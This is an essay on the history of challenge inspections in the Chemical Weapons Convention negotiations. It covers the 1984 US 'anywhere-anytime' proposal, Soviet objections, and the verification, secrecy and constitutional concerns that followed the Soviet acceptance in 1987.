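# How the United States retreated from anytime-anywhere inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what it implies for AI agreements

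## What is a challenge inspection, and why did a chemical weapons ban need one?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva over more than two decades and completed the text in 1992, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* calls it the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction and back the ban with strict international verification. In arms control, verification means checking that the parties do what they have promised.

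Most of that checking consists of routine inspections, regular visits to sites that a state has declared. A challenge inspection starts when one member of the treaty (the requesting state) suspects another (the inspected state) of a violation and asks for an international team to visit a particular site, whether or not the inspected state has declared it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, supplies the inspectors for both. In 1984 the United States proposed that no state be allowed to refuse a challenge inspection of its military or other government sites, but by 1991 it was asking for weaker rules. The argument for such inspections was that a chemical weapons programme can look very much like ordinary industry.

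### Why chemical weapons are hard to verify

Manufacturers use the solvent thiodiglycol, for example, in ballpoint-pen ink, plastics, photographic developer and textile dyeing. It is also one chemical step away from sulfur mustard, the blistering agent usually called mustard gas, according to *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress. A customs officer looking at a drum of thiodiglycol cannot tell which use the buyer intends.

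Counting the chemicals does not solve this problem. Between 1989 and 1991 a working group of Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, studied whether comparing thiodiglycol production with legitimate consumption would reveal diversion to weapons. The group concluded that the method would require continuous monitoring of every plant able to make the solvent, and that ordinary data errors could still hide the loss of significant quantities. Within a single plant, OTA put the accuracy of such accounting at 2 to 3 per cent, too coarse to rule out a militarily significant diversion. The problem is harder for nerve agents, because companies trade billions of pounds of the relevant phosphorus compounds.

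From the outside, a plant that can make chemical agents looks like any other chemical plant, and there are roughly a hundred times as many civilian chemical plants as nuclear weapon facilities. A government could also convert a pesticide factory to make chemical agents within weeks or months. OTA estimated that more than 100 countries could produce simple chemical weapons such as mustard or phosgene, whether or not they intended to.

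Filled munitions are just as difficult for inspectors. A chemical shell looks the same as a high-explosive shell, and even its painted markings prove little. Smithson pointed out in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay on the treaty's first two years, that a cheating state could put the right markings on harmless shells, show those to inspectors and keep some of its real weapons elsewhere. Inspectors therefore have to sample the contents. A stockpile of 100 tons of nerve agent would be enough to matter in many conflicts, yet it would fit into a dozen trailer-trucks, and a pilot plant producing 10 tons a year could accumulate it in a decade.

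Chemistry does help inspectors in one way, because making mustard and nerve agents leaves residues that last for weeks, and sometimes years. Laboratory instruments can detect these residues at a few parts per trillion, but the best methods require a sample from the site, so inspectors have to get inside to use them. OTA also warned that chemical analysis can produce false positives, so a suspicious sample has to be weighed with other evidence.

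### Checking declarations and finding what a state hides

In April 1984, US Vice President George Bush argued to the Geneva negotiators that the parties to a ban would need to know that every declared weapons stock and production plant was gone, and that no stocks or plants had been left undeclared. In the speech, printed in full in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he called the undeclared sites "our most formidable challenge".

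In a routine inspection, inspectors visit the stocks and plants a state has declared and check whether the declaration is accurate. If a state declares a bunker full of mustard shells, for example, they count the shells, attach tamperproof tags to some, take samples to confirm the contents, and later watch the stock being destroyed.

The same inspectors would have no reason to visit a factory that the state had left off its list. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes a fictional case of this kind, which 28 specialists from eight countries worked through at a meeting in Washington. In the case, a country has declared none of the plants at a chemical complex of about 700 acres that makes agricultural chemicals and light machinery. An American doctor reports that a worker told her one of the plants was producing "gas warfare agents".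 The United States has also intercepted a phone call in which two managers argue about a shortage of ingredients for a Ministry of Defence order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. None of this proves a violation, but a challenge inspection would allow an international team to visit the site and investigate.

The fictional case also shows how challenge inspections and intelligence depend on each other. Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so somebody has to tell them which site to visit, probably a government with spies and satellites. That government often cannot publish what it knows without exposing its sources, and other states may not believe an accusation without evidence. An international team can collect evidence that does not depend on secret sources, though that evidence may not be conclusive. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as plain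 as a filled shell and would more often find a pattern of discrepancies that pointed to a violation.

Deterrence matters at least as much. If a treaty provided only for routine inspections, a government that meant to cheat would do so at an undeclared site, where those inspections could not catch it. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, called this a loophole and noted a smaller one: some declared plants would handle quantities too small for routine monitoring. Challenge inspections would put both kinds of site at risk of a visit.

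Challenge inspections would also have drawbacks that routine inspections do not. A request for one implies an accusation. Bernauer recorded that Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China were reluctant to support the idea. Delegations from every political group worried that a state might use a request to embarrass a rival or to gather military and commercial intelligence. Any government that gained the right to send inspectors to secret sites abroad would also have to admit them to its own.

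### What came before

Until the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored their arms control agreements without entering each other's territory. They relied on what diplomats call national technical means, chiefly satellites and other intelligence. Smithson recounts that they began inspecting each other's sites under a disarmament treaty only in 1988, the year after they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

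Satellites are good at spotting large, distinctive objects like missile silos. They can also pick up hints of a chemical weapons plant, such as a remote location, multiple fences, air-defence batteries and dead vegetation nearby. OTA judged that looking for these signs would have worked well against Iraq but failed against a state that put its weapons production inside a large commercial complex. Relying on this kind of monitoring was also politically objectionable, because only the two superpowers had the satellites and intelligence services to do it. They might not share what they learned, for fear of revealing how they had learned it, and every other party to a ban would have had to take their word.

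On-site inspection had precedents. West Germany accepted international inspections in the 1950s as a condition of joining the Western alliance. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, provides for "special inspections" that Bernauer regards as the forerunner of the challenge inspection. The treaties on poison gas and germ warfare had nothing comparable.

The first of these treaties, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves states free to develop, make and store them. About 40 governments reserved the right to use such weapons if an enemy used them first, so most states came to treat the Protocol as a ban on first use only. Italy, a party since 1928, used mustard gas in Abyssinia in 1935 and 1936; some sources put the casualties as high as 15,000.

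The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned development, production and stockpiling, but it too lacked a system of inspections. The United States and Britain accepted this because they thought biological weapons were too unpredictable to be of much military use, so a cheat would gain little. They argued that a ban on chemical weapons would need much closer checking, because armies had used them repeatedly and might want to again. Bernauer advises some scepticism about this argument, because military officers saw value in chemical weapons and were reluctant to give them up, and demanding verification that the Soviet Union was sure to reject was also a way to delay a ban.

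Events in the 1980s strengthened the argument for verification. In remarks in the Reagan Library's *U.S. Proposal for Ban on Chemical Weapons* (1984), President Ronald Reagan cited the use of chemical weapons in Afghanistan, Southeast Asia and the Iran–Iraq war as evidence that the early treaties had failed. The evidence was strongest for the Iran–Iraq war, where United Nations teams investigated on the ground. Iranian sources attributed about 50,000 casualties to Iraqi chemical weapons, including some 5,000 deaths.

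### The Conference on Disarmament

The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a forty-state body that meets in Geneva. Every member except China belonged to one of three political groups: ten Western states, eight Socialist states, and a "Group of 21" of neutral and non-aligned countries such as India, Brazil and Sweden. The Conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A rule on inspections therefore had to satisfy both the states with the most to hide and those that wanted the strictest checks.

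From 1984 a committee of the Conference kept its work in a draft treaty known as the rolling text, which it revised at the end of each session. Wording that everyone accepted went into the text. Where delegations disagreed, the rival versions could go in brackets, and governments could record their objections in footnotes. None of it was binding, but it kept a record from year to year of what the delegates had settled and what they still disputed.

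Verification was the main issue they had not settled. Western governments regarded compulsory international inspections as a condition of any treaty. The Socialist states preferred national means, or what each government could do for itself, and their 1972 draft treaty provided for little else beyond consultations and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In 1979 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed that a state might request an inspection, but the Socialist states held that the other side could always decline. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted systematic inspections of the destruction of declared stockpiles, but not compulsory inspections on request. By the start of 1984, East and West were moving closer on inspecting declared sites but remained far apart on inspecting sites that a state might conceal.

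### The British paper of February 1984

Britain addressed this second problem directly in *Verification and Compliance* (1984), a working paper (CD/431) dated 10 February 1984. Richard Luce, the Foreign Office minister who presented the proposals in Geneva four days later, described them to Parliament that July as "important proposals on challenge inspection in cases of suspected non-compliance" (Hansard, 1984). Delegates had already discussed the subject in the summer of 1983, before the American draft treaty arrived in April 1984.

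The United Kingdom argued that challenge inspections had to supplement routine ones, not replace them, and had to apply "irrespective of whether or not a site was declared". Under its proposal, a state with a suspicion would take its information to a committee of all the parties, which would have up to seven days to obtain an explanation from the accused government. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, a smaller executive council or fact-finding panel would have up to seven more days to initiate an inspection, and would report within three months. Britain asked only that a request rest on reasonable grounds for concern, and declined to specify how much evidence it would need because it believed cases would differ too widely.

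Residues inside a production line might well survive two weeks, but a government could move a dozen truckloads of nerve agent in a night or two. The British proposal would therefore have worked better against hidden factories than against hidden stockpiles.

The harder question was whether a government could refuse an inspection. The United Kingdom wanted every party to be under "a stringent obligation" to accept challenge inspections, but recognised that some states would not sign a treaty that never let them refuse, even in exceptional circumstances. It therefore proposed to keep a right of refusal but attach consequences to it. A state that turned inspectors away would have seven days to propose another way to establish the facts beyond reasonable doubt. If it offered nothing acceptable, the requesting state could present more detailed information and ask again. A further refusal would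 send the case to the full committee and then, if necessary, to the UN Security Council. In certain circumstances, the refusal would count as prima facie evidence of a breach. The last resort was withdrawal from the treaty.

These steps might have worked against a small country, but they were much less useful against the United States or the Soviet Union, which held by far the largest chemical arsenals and could each veto a resolution in the Security Council. Two months later, the American draft removed the right to refuse inspections of military and other government sites.

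## What exactly did the United States propose in 1984?

Vice President Bush presented the American draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 18 April 1984. The draft, which diplomats call CD/500 after its document number, would have banned the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of chemical weapons. It closely followed a paper of "detailed views" that the United States (1983) had circulated fourteen months earlier, so delegates already knew much of its content. The new part was a procedure Bush called the "open invitation", in which every party would agree in advance to admit international inspectors to certain sites at short notice.

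In his speech, which the Conference on Disarmament printed in its record, Bush offered to open American "military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities". He did not offer to open privately owned plants on the same terms, and private companies owned most of the American chemical industry. Many accounts make the offer sound wider than it was. Smithson summed it up as inspections at any time and any place with no right of refusal, and The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1984 that a country could demand an inspection "anywhere, anytime" it suspected a violation.

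The slogan came from the administration itself. About two weeks before the speech, Reagan decided in a secret White House directive, *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), to propose an "anywhere-anytime" system of challenge inspections for military sites and other sites that a government owned or controlled. "Anywhere" meant only these sites, a limit that people often left out when they repeated the phrase.

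### What the draft would have required

Article X of the draft covered military and other government sites. According to Bernauer, any party could request an inspection at any time, and the government under suspicion would get 48 hours' notice and have no right to refuse.

Soviet critics gave a different figure for the deadline. In a 1984 pamphlet, *To Ban Chemical Weapons* (online at the Marxists Internet Archive), they complained that inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours and would not have to give a reason. The two figures may refer to different stages, such as notice of an inspection and entry to the site. Either way, the timetable was far tighter than the one in Britain's February proposal, which allowed up to two weeks before an inspection began. The owners of a small stockpile might still have time to truck it away, but they would have to hurry, and a satellite might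 spot them.

A government that suspected a violation had to go through a Fact-Finding Panel of five states, and only the panel could start an inspection. Two of the five would be Western, two Socialist and one non-aligned, and both the United States and the Soviet Union would have seats. Bernauer described the panel as a "political filter". Most parties to the treaty would have had no seat on it, so a small country that suspected its neighbour would have depended on other governments to act. "Anytime" therefore also needed a qualification, because a country could request an inspection at any time but the panel would decide whether to send inspectors.

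Article XI covered all other sites, including private factories, but it allowed the government that received an inspection request to refuse. Bernauer traced the difference to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". The drafters thought a search of government property would count as reasonable. But a private owner had a constitutional right to turn away people who wanted to search the premises without good cause, and the drafters included the right of refusal in Article XI to respect that right.

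If the state owned the hypothetical chemical complex that Tucker's specialists discussed, its government would have had to let inspectors in two days after receiving notice. If a private company owned the complex, the government could have turned the inspectors away, even with the same evidence against it.

### Private companies and state factories

This arrangement suited a country with a large private chemical industry. In the Soviet Union the state owned the factories, so Article X would have applied to all of them. Tass, the Soviet news agency, pointed out within days that every Soviet chemical works would be open to inspection, while most American ones would not. The Press' *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984), published in New Zealand on 21 April, quoted Tass as calling this "a very strange American interpretation of a verifiable agreement".

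According to the Soviet pamphlet, an American reporter raised the same point at a press conference in Washington on 19 April. The reporter asked a State Department spokesman whether he saw anything unequal in a rule that opened all Soviet facilities but left out factories like those of Olin Mathieson, a privately owned American chemical company. The pamphlet claimed that the spokesman gave no coherent answer, though it was hardly a neutral source. It added that the rule would also cause trouble for non-aligned and Western countries that had nationalised part of their industry.

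Their other complaint concerned the most poisonous substances. The United States wanted private companies to keep the right to make "super-toxic lethal" chemicals for medicine, research, farming and industry. The Soviet Union wanted to confine all such production to one specialised plant under strict control. If the American view prevailed on both points, some of the factories best able to make a nerve agent could keep challenge inspectors out. This objection was stronger than the complaint about fairness, because a government that wanted to break the treaty could place the work with a private company and then refuse an inspection under Article XI.

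The pamphlet overstated its case, however, when it said that the draft would exempt private industry from control. The draft exempted private plants only from compulsory challenge inspections. The pamphlet omitted the inspections that a government could accept under Article XI. It had also objected, a few lines earlier, that international inspectors would regularly visit chemical plants working for peaceful purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a general exemption.

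The constitutional explanation is plausible, since any American treaty had to respect the Fourth Amendment. But it would not have reassured a Soviet official whose own factories had no such protection. The exemption also benefited American companies, which would not have to worry about foreign inspectors arriving at two days' notice and learning how they made their products.

In April 1986 the United States amended the draft to avoid discriminating against states with little or no private chemical industry. As Bernauer explains, the new wording extended Article X to any facility, private or public, that supplied goods or services to a party's government. A company that made solvents for the army would now have to admit inspectors, while one that sold weedkiller only to farmers could still rely on Article XI.

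The amendment closed much of the gap, at least on paper. A private factory that secretly made nerve agent for its government would be supplying goods to that government, so Article X would apply to it. But the connection would be hard to prove. In the imaginary case, the only sign that the complex was working for the Ministry of Defence was an intercepted telephone call, and the government could deny that it was a customer. The inspectors' right to enter the plant might then depend on whether it supplied the government, which is what they wanted to enter to find out.

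Soviet negotiators kept asking which facilities the American rules would cover, and in August and September 1989 they were still complaining that they had not received a proper answer. They wanted the rules to apply to all private installations, with or without government contracts, including plants that American multinationals owned abroad.

Ownership was only part of the disagreement. By June 1986, two months after the amendment, the United States had brought a large part of its private industry under the compulsory rules, but the Soviet Union still objected to compulsory inspection itself. That month Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official who followed the talks, said there was "not much progress and not much prospect for progress". *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*, in the Los Angeles Times, identified the Soviet refusal to allow inspections at short notice as a key obstacle.

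### Bush's case for openness

Bush rested his case on deterrence. "The essence of verification is deterrence of violations through the risk of detection," he told the delegates. A government considering a secret stockpile has to weigh the military advantage against the chance of getting caught. Under the open invitation, inspectors could visit any military base or state factory where it might hide the stockpile.

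Inspections would also help after a violation. Other governments would need evidence before they could agree on a response, and Bush expected international inspectors to collect it. He thought the main beneficiaries would be countries that had no chemical weapons or were willing to give them up, since they had the most to fear from a neighbour that secretly kept some. He said that chemical weapons were easy to make and hide, and that the parties had to make it difficult for anyone, including the United States ("for ourselves"), to do so undetected.

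Bush then said that all governments have secrets, but that some spoke as if openness hurt their interests alone. He was plainly thinking of the Soviet Union, which regarded intrusive inspection as a cover for spying. Every state would bear a burden, he said, including the United States. Openness of this kind "would come at a price", and the American government was willing to accept that because an effective ban was worth so much. He also hoped the example would help in other arms control talks and remove unfounded suspicions between governments.

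Bush gave no examples of what the United States might lose by allowing inspections. An international team looking for nerve agent at an American air base might see aircraft, electronics or documents that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. It could learn something just by walking through a building, without breaking any rule. Bush did not say how the United States would protect such things, or how much it was prepared to lose.

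Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet ambassador, spoke next. He talked mostly about nuclear weapons and the Soviet view of verification, and promised near the end to study the American draft "as we study all documents". In the Soviet view, the form of inspection should depend on the purpose of each agreement. He included "challenge" inspections among the methods the Soviet Union would accept for a chemical weapons ban, but his government still wanted them to be voluntary.

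Issraelyan also accused the United States and Britain of using verification to avoid disarmament. He cited the proposed nuclear test ban, saying the two governments insisted on discussing how to verify it while blocking negotiations on the ban itself. Soviet officials soon made the same accusation about the chemical weapons draft.

### Did Washington expect the Soviet Union to accept?

The Soviet Union attacked the proposal before Bush left for Geneva. At the White House on 16 April, Reagan predicted hard negotiations and said he hoped the Soviet Union would respond in good faith once it had seen the full text. A reporter then told him that the Soviets were calling the proposal a "propaganda trick" and unacceptable on its face, and asked whether there was any hope of serious negotiation. Bush answered that it was "a very serious proposal" (Reagan Library, 1984).

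The Soviet Union did not change its mind after seeing the text. The Press' *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984), a news agency report, quotes Issraelyan telling the Conference in late July that the draft had created "major and hopeless tangles which had not existed before". He added that a treaty might be further away than it had been a year earlier. In the same report, Louis Fields, the chief American delegate, who had spent several weeks explaining the draft, complained that Moscow rejected American ideas on verification without offering any of its own. Other American sources suspected that the Soviets were stalling because progress on a well-publicised American draft might help Reagan win re-election that November.

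The Soviet pamphlet argued that the administration wanted to disrupt the talks while appearing willing to negotiate in an election year. It predicted that once the Soviet Union had refused terms that nobody could accept, the administration would ask Congress for money to build new chemical weapons. The Pentagon particularly wanted binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until they mix on the way to the target and form a nerve agent.

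Part of this theory has support in American documents. Bush told the Conference that his government was preparing in case it had to produce modern chemical weapons because there was no ban. In the April directive, Reagan asked for a strategy to explain why the modernisation programme mattered to deterrence and to the negotiations, and to keep the programme going until a ban was effective. Supporters of new weapons also used the Soviet response in their arguments. In 1986 the Association of the United States Army, in *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, listed the lack of a serious reply to Bush's draft among the signs that American restraint had failed. The association complained that the Soviets had continued producing chemical weapons after the United States stopped in 1969.

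This does not prove that the administration meant the draft to fail. A government that wanted a treaty could also want new weapons, either as a bargaining chip or in case the talks collapsed. Under Reagan's directive, the weapons programme was to continue only until an effective ban made it unnecessary.

The directive is the best evidence that the open invitation was not purely theatre, because Reagan wrote it for his own officials and classified it as secret. It remained secret for decades, and the CIA approved a copy for release in 2011. Its reasoning is very close to that of the public speech, whereas one might expect the two to differ if the invitation had been only for show. Reagan justified the inspections by the greater risk of detection and the need for evidence after a violation, and Bush gave the same reasons in Geneva two weeks later.

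The White House was also planning for the possibility that the proposal would succeed. Reagan ordered a programme to examine security measures for sensitive sites that were unrelated to chemical weapons but might face a challenge inspection at short notice. He would have had no reason to do this if he had been certain that no inspector would ever come. He also wanted American diplomats to hold informal talks with the Soviet Union on special arrangements to make Soviet compliance more likely. He wanted the two countries to agree, before signing any treaty, that their declarations of stocks and factories were accurate and complete. This last condition was a reasonable one to set for the country that held the other large chemical arsenal, though a sceptic could call it one more obstacle to a treaty.

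American preparations had started before 1984. A chronology by the Federation of American Scientists records that in June 1983 the United States gave the Conference a paper on how inspectors could verify the destruction of stockpiles. In August it invited delegations to a November workshop on verification at a chemical weapons destruction site in Tooele, Utah. Fifty diplomats from thirty countries attended, but the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, apart from Romania, declined.

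Washington had little reason to expect a quick Soviet acceptance. The Soviet Union had agreed only that February to let inspectors be continuously present where it destroyed its weapons, and it had always insisted on the right to refuse a requested inspection. It had also walked out of two sets of nuclear arms talks five months before Bush's speech. Bush treated the draft as an opening position, telling the delegates that he did not expect the final treaty to match it exactly.

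The administration most likely wanted a strict treaty, thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse the strictest part of it for some time, and was comfortable with either result. Different officials could support the same draft for different reasons, and we cannot tell from a presidential directive what each of them privately hoped for. The prospect of a refusal made the offer easier to approve. Reagan decided to propose the inspections and, in the same document, told his officials to start looking for ways to protect secret sites from them. Bush could therefore promise to accept the burdens of openness before anyone in the government had worked out how great they were.

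Despite Soviet criticism and American complaints, many of the draft's provisions went into the rolling text, and the Federation of American Scientists describes the draft as the basis of the later discussions. The dispute over compulsory inspection lasted until 6 August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister told the Conference that his government accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

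## Why did the United States change its mind?

Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, gave the United States what it had been requesting for three years when he announced that Soviet negotiators would now work to make compulsory challenge inspections legally binding. He also invited the delegates to a military site at Shikhany to see the standard types of Soviet chemical weapon and watch mobile equipment destroy them, and later to a destruction plant under construction near Chapayevsk. His speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987), the French edition of the record.

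In public, an American spokesman said only that his delegation was studying the offer with interest, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space*. Officials in Washington were warier. In a briefing book for Shevardnadze's visit that September, the State Department (1987) wrote that the Soviets "claim to accept" inspection of all facilities without refusal, and added "fine print still unknown".

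The same briefing paper repeated the American position that prompt, mandatory challenge inspection was essential at all relevant facilities. Friedersdorf, the American ambassador in Geneva, had taken this position on 23 July, two weeks before the Soviet announcement, when he said that inspections should cover all relevant sites, whether private or government-owned (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Twenty Fourth Plenary Meeting*, 1987). He suggested that the Soviet delegation could propose better wording if it still found the American text unclear. American policy therefore did not change in the summer of 1987, but the United States became much more likely to have to accept such inspections itself.

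Suppose an official in 1984 had put the chance of Soviet acceptance at one in twenty. He would have given any harm from inspectors inside American bases a twentieth of its full weight, while the credit for making a bold offer came immediately. After the Soviets accepted in August 1987, he would have had to count nearly all of that harm, along with nearly all of the benefit of sending inspectors to Soviet bases. Soviet acceptance therefore did not by itself turn a good bargain into a bad one, but it gave officials a reason to work out properly whether the bargain was good.

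It also made an American retreat more embarrassing. The State Department believed Moscow was pushing for year-round talks, and for most of the drafting to be finished in 1987, to stop the American binary weapons programme. Final assembly of the new weapons was due to begin on 1 December. In Geneva, Shevardnadze had attacked those who drafted the treaty with the left hand while filling binary munitions with the right. By December the Federation of American Scientists was describing a future treaty under which challenge inspections would take place within 48 hours of a request, with no right of refusal.

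### The reciprocity problem

The reciprocity problem is that a government that wants strong rights to inspect other countries' secret sites has to grant the same rights over its own.

A government that suspects another country of hiding weapons does not know where they are, so it asks for a right to search any site. The other country will not agree unless it gets the same right. The government must therefore open all its own sites, including those where it keeps secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspections could expose those secrets even if the government fully obeyed the treaty. It would like exceptions for its most sensitive sites, but every party signs the same text, so a dishonest government could use the exception that protects an honest government's secret aircraft to hide nerve agent.

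Shevardnadze said the Soviet Union was opening its territory to missile inspectors, but there could be no full trust without complete reciprocity. He wanted access to American military installations in other countries as well.

The great powers had avoided the problem in an earlier treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives states with nuclear weapons different obligations from states without them. Campora, the Argentine ambassador, who spoke straight after Shevardnadze, was pleased that under the chemical ban every party would have the same rights and duties and face the same verification. That was fair in form, but a country with hundreds of secret military projects had far more to lose from the common rule than a country with none.

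A government that is complying with a treaty may still have reason to fear inspection, because inspectors can learn about more than compliance. An inspector beside a launch pad might confirm that a rocket carried no weapon and also learn a good deal about a spy satellite. Many people would say that a government with nothing to hide has nothing to fear, and Shevardnadze made a similar argument about weapons in space. He said that a state with no intention of putting them there could not object to international inspection of its space programme. He may have seen the difficulty, since he proposed that governments give the inspectors data "of a general character" about each object.

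### The same problem with missiles

The United States had already faced this problem in its talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. In March 1987 it proposed inspections at "any time and place". The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Under the treaty that followed, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

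When the United States asked for inspections of suspect sites, Soviet negotiators responded with a broader request. According to State Department briefing papers, it covered any American military base or manufacturing plant, public or private, anywhere in the world. One of the papers hints that officials saw this as an indirect way of rejecting the idea. Whether or not it was, the reply was effective because Soviet negotiators could enlarge an American demand and ask whether the United States would accept it at home.

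In August the United States sharply cut the number of on-site inspections it wanted in the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley denied that the United States was softening its position. Other officials said the new plan would prevent cheating without giving the Soviets an opening to spy.

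There was also a technical reason for the cut. In late July the Soviet Union had agreed that both countries would give up all missiles in two classes, everywhere. That would leave no permitted missiles in those classes to tag, and a satellite photograph of a single launcher might be enough to prove a violation. This explains some of the simplification, but not why officials brought up espionage. The chemical ban was always going to be total too, but that did not help with verification, because a photograph of a drum or a shell would not show what was inside.

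The finished missile treaty let inspectors visit specified sites, but not undeclared sites that they found suspicious. Greco (1991) pointed out this gap in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome. He also recorded that the United States had refused more intrusive inspection of missile factories on national security grounds.

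In the talks on conventional forces in Europe, the United States took the opposite position on factories. It wanted inspectors to monitor production of the equipment the treaty limited, such as tanks. The treaty applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, so American factories would have been exempt. France and Britain called the idea unacceptable, objecting that they would have to open their industry while plants in the United States, Canada and the eastern Soviet Union stayed closed.

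The comparison is useful because the same government assessed much the same kind of inspection twice within a few years. It supported factory inspections when the burden would fall on other countries and opposed them when it would bear the burden itself. The two negotiations also differed in other ways, such as that a nuclear missile plant holds more valuable secrets than a tank factory. But France and Britain behaved in the same way, which suggests that the problem was not unique to the United States.

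### Military and intelligence secrets

The United States had worried about its secret sites since it first made the open invitation, and Reagan ordered a study of how to protect them in the same 1984 White House directive. While the Soviet Union refused inspections, the study was a precaution, because inspectors might never come.

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, an official American explanation of the missile treaty, gives some idea of what the government wanted to protect. It lists nuclear and conventional forces outside the treaty, along with "sensitive intelligence and defense facilities". American negotiators had designed the treaty's short-notice inspections to avoid exposing any of these.

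Chemical inspections would be harder to confine than missile inspections. A dangerous quantity of nerve agent fits in a small container, so inspectors may have good reason to open a cupboard that they could ignore if they were looking for a missile. They would also want to take samples, and instruments that detect traces of nerve agent can detect traces of other substances. If inspectors swabbed a workbench at a nuclear weapons plant, a foreign laboratory might learn which materials the engineers were using. At an intelligence station, what inspectors saw could reveal more than their samples, since the size and direction of the antennas might show whose signals the station was collecting.

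The host could try to cover or remove secret equipment before the inspectors arrived, but the American draft allowed a day or two at most. That might be enough time to cover an aircraft with a tarpaulin, but not to disguise a building. A longer delay would have protected American secrets better but also given a violator more time to move chemical shells.

The inspectors were another worry. Those under the missile treaty came from one rival government, but inspectors for the chemical ban would work for an international organisation and might come from many countries. Greco thought the ban could create a greater risk of losing confidential information than any earlier arms control agreement.

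The experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, was more reassuring. Its inspectors may not disclose industrial secrets, the inspected country must approve their appointment and can send escorts with them, and the agency's director general controls the release of information. Greco reported few cases of alleged misconduct, none very significant. He even saw a danger in too much secrecy, because strict rules had left the public with too little information about the agency's findings. But the IAEA mostly dealt with known stocks of nuclear material in civilian plants, so its good record did not show what would happen if international inspectors entered an American weapons laboratory.

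The Pentagon itself had once favoured compulsory challenge inspections. In a position paper from the Nixon or Ford years, it proposed mandatory on-site inspection of suspected violations. An international group would have screened out invalid complaints, and no single country could have vetoed an inspection. The Soviet Union was rejecting such inspections at the time, so the Pentagon could make the proposal without much risk of having to carry it out. The paper still shows that the department had not always opposed these inspections on principle. Its officials could support them in the abstract, as Reagan's officials did in 1984.

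### What the chemical companies wanted

Chemical companies also had secrets to protect. An inspector who saw a plant's temperatures, pressures, catalysts or production records might learn how to copy a valuable process, and a competitor could profit from that information for years. The United States had extended compulsory inspection to much of its private industry in 1986, so one might have expected companies to lead the opposition.

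According to Greco, the major Western chemical industry associations declared support in principle for the ban once the talks sped up in the late 1980s. The main American association was the Chemical Manufacturers Association. In return for their support, the associations insisted on adequate protection for confidential business information. Their representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, which Greco considered highly useful. Friedersdorf told the Conference in July 1987 that a meeting of industry experts had clarified several issues.

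In September 1989, at a conference of governments and industry in Canberra, many of the associations repeated their support and offered to monitor and regulate themselves to help complete the treaty. Self-monitoring would not have satisfied a government that suspected a company of helping a weapons programme, but the offer makes it unlikely that industry wanted to wreck the talks.

Companies had practical reasons to cooperate. In many industrialised countries, officials already inspected chemical plants to protect workers' health and the environment. These checks were usually less thorough than the treaty would require, but they had given firms experience of letting outsiders in while protecting commercial information. Challenge inspections would also affect far fewer firms than routine inspections, and a company could be relaxed about them if it thought nobody was likely to suspect it.

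Governments sometimes spoke on the industry's behalf. Yamada, the Japanese ambassador, warned in July 1987 that the negotiators must not impede the industry's legitimate activities. Campora said more broadly that strict controls might hold back peaceful chemistry, while looser ones would reduce confidence in the treaty. Neither treated these concerns as a reason to abandon inspections.

The companies mainly demanded that inspectors keep what they learned confidential. Negotiators could largely meet that demand by limiting which documents inspectors could see and penalizing leaks. A military laboratory might not accept those safeguards, because in some cases it would not want a foreign inspector to see its equipment at all.

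### The Fourth and Fifth Amendments

Private companies also had constitutional rights, which had shaped the American draft from the beginning. The most detailed study of these rights is *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman 1992), written for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency.

The inspectors would work for an international organisation, but the paper concluded that American courts would treat their inspections as acts of the United States. The Constitution would therefore apply. No treaty can override it, so a company that believed an inspection had violated its rights could go to court, and a judge might have to rule against the treaty.

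The Fourth Amendment usually requires the government to get a warrant from a neutral magistrate before it searches private property. Whether this would obstruct an inspection depended on who owned the site. Government facilities posed no problem, because the Constitution does not protect the federal government from searches. The government could probably require private firms to waive their protection as a condition of a contract or licence, provided the waiver was reasonably related to the government's interest. Stockton recommended requiring such waivers from contractors and licensees whose work involved national security.

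Other private plants were more difficult. American courts sometimes allow inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, where a business knows in advance that inspectors will come and what they will check. Stockton thought Congress could create such a system for plants that handled the chemicals of greatest concern. It would cover routine inspections, but the draft treaty would first have to specify how often inspectors could come and what they could examine.

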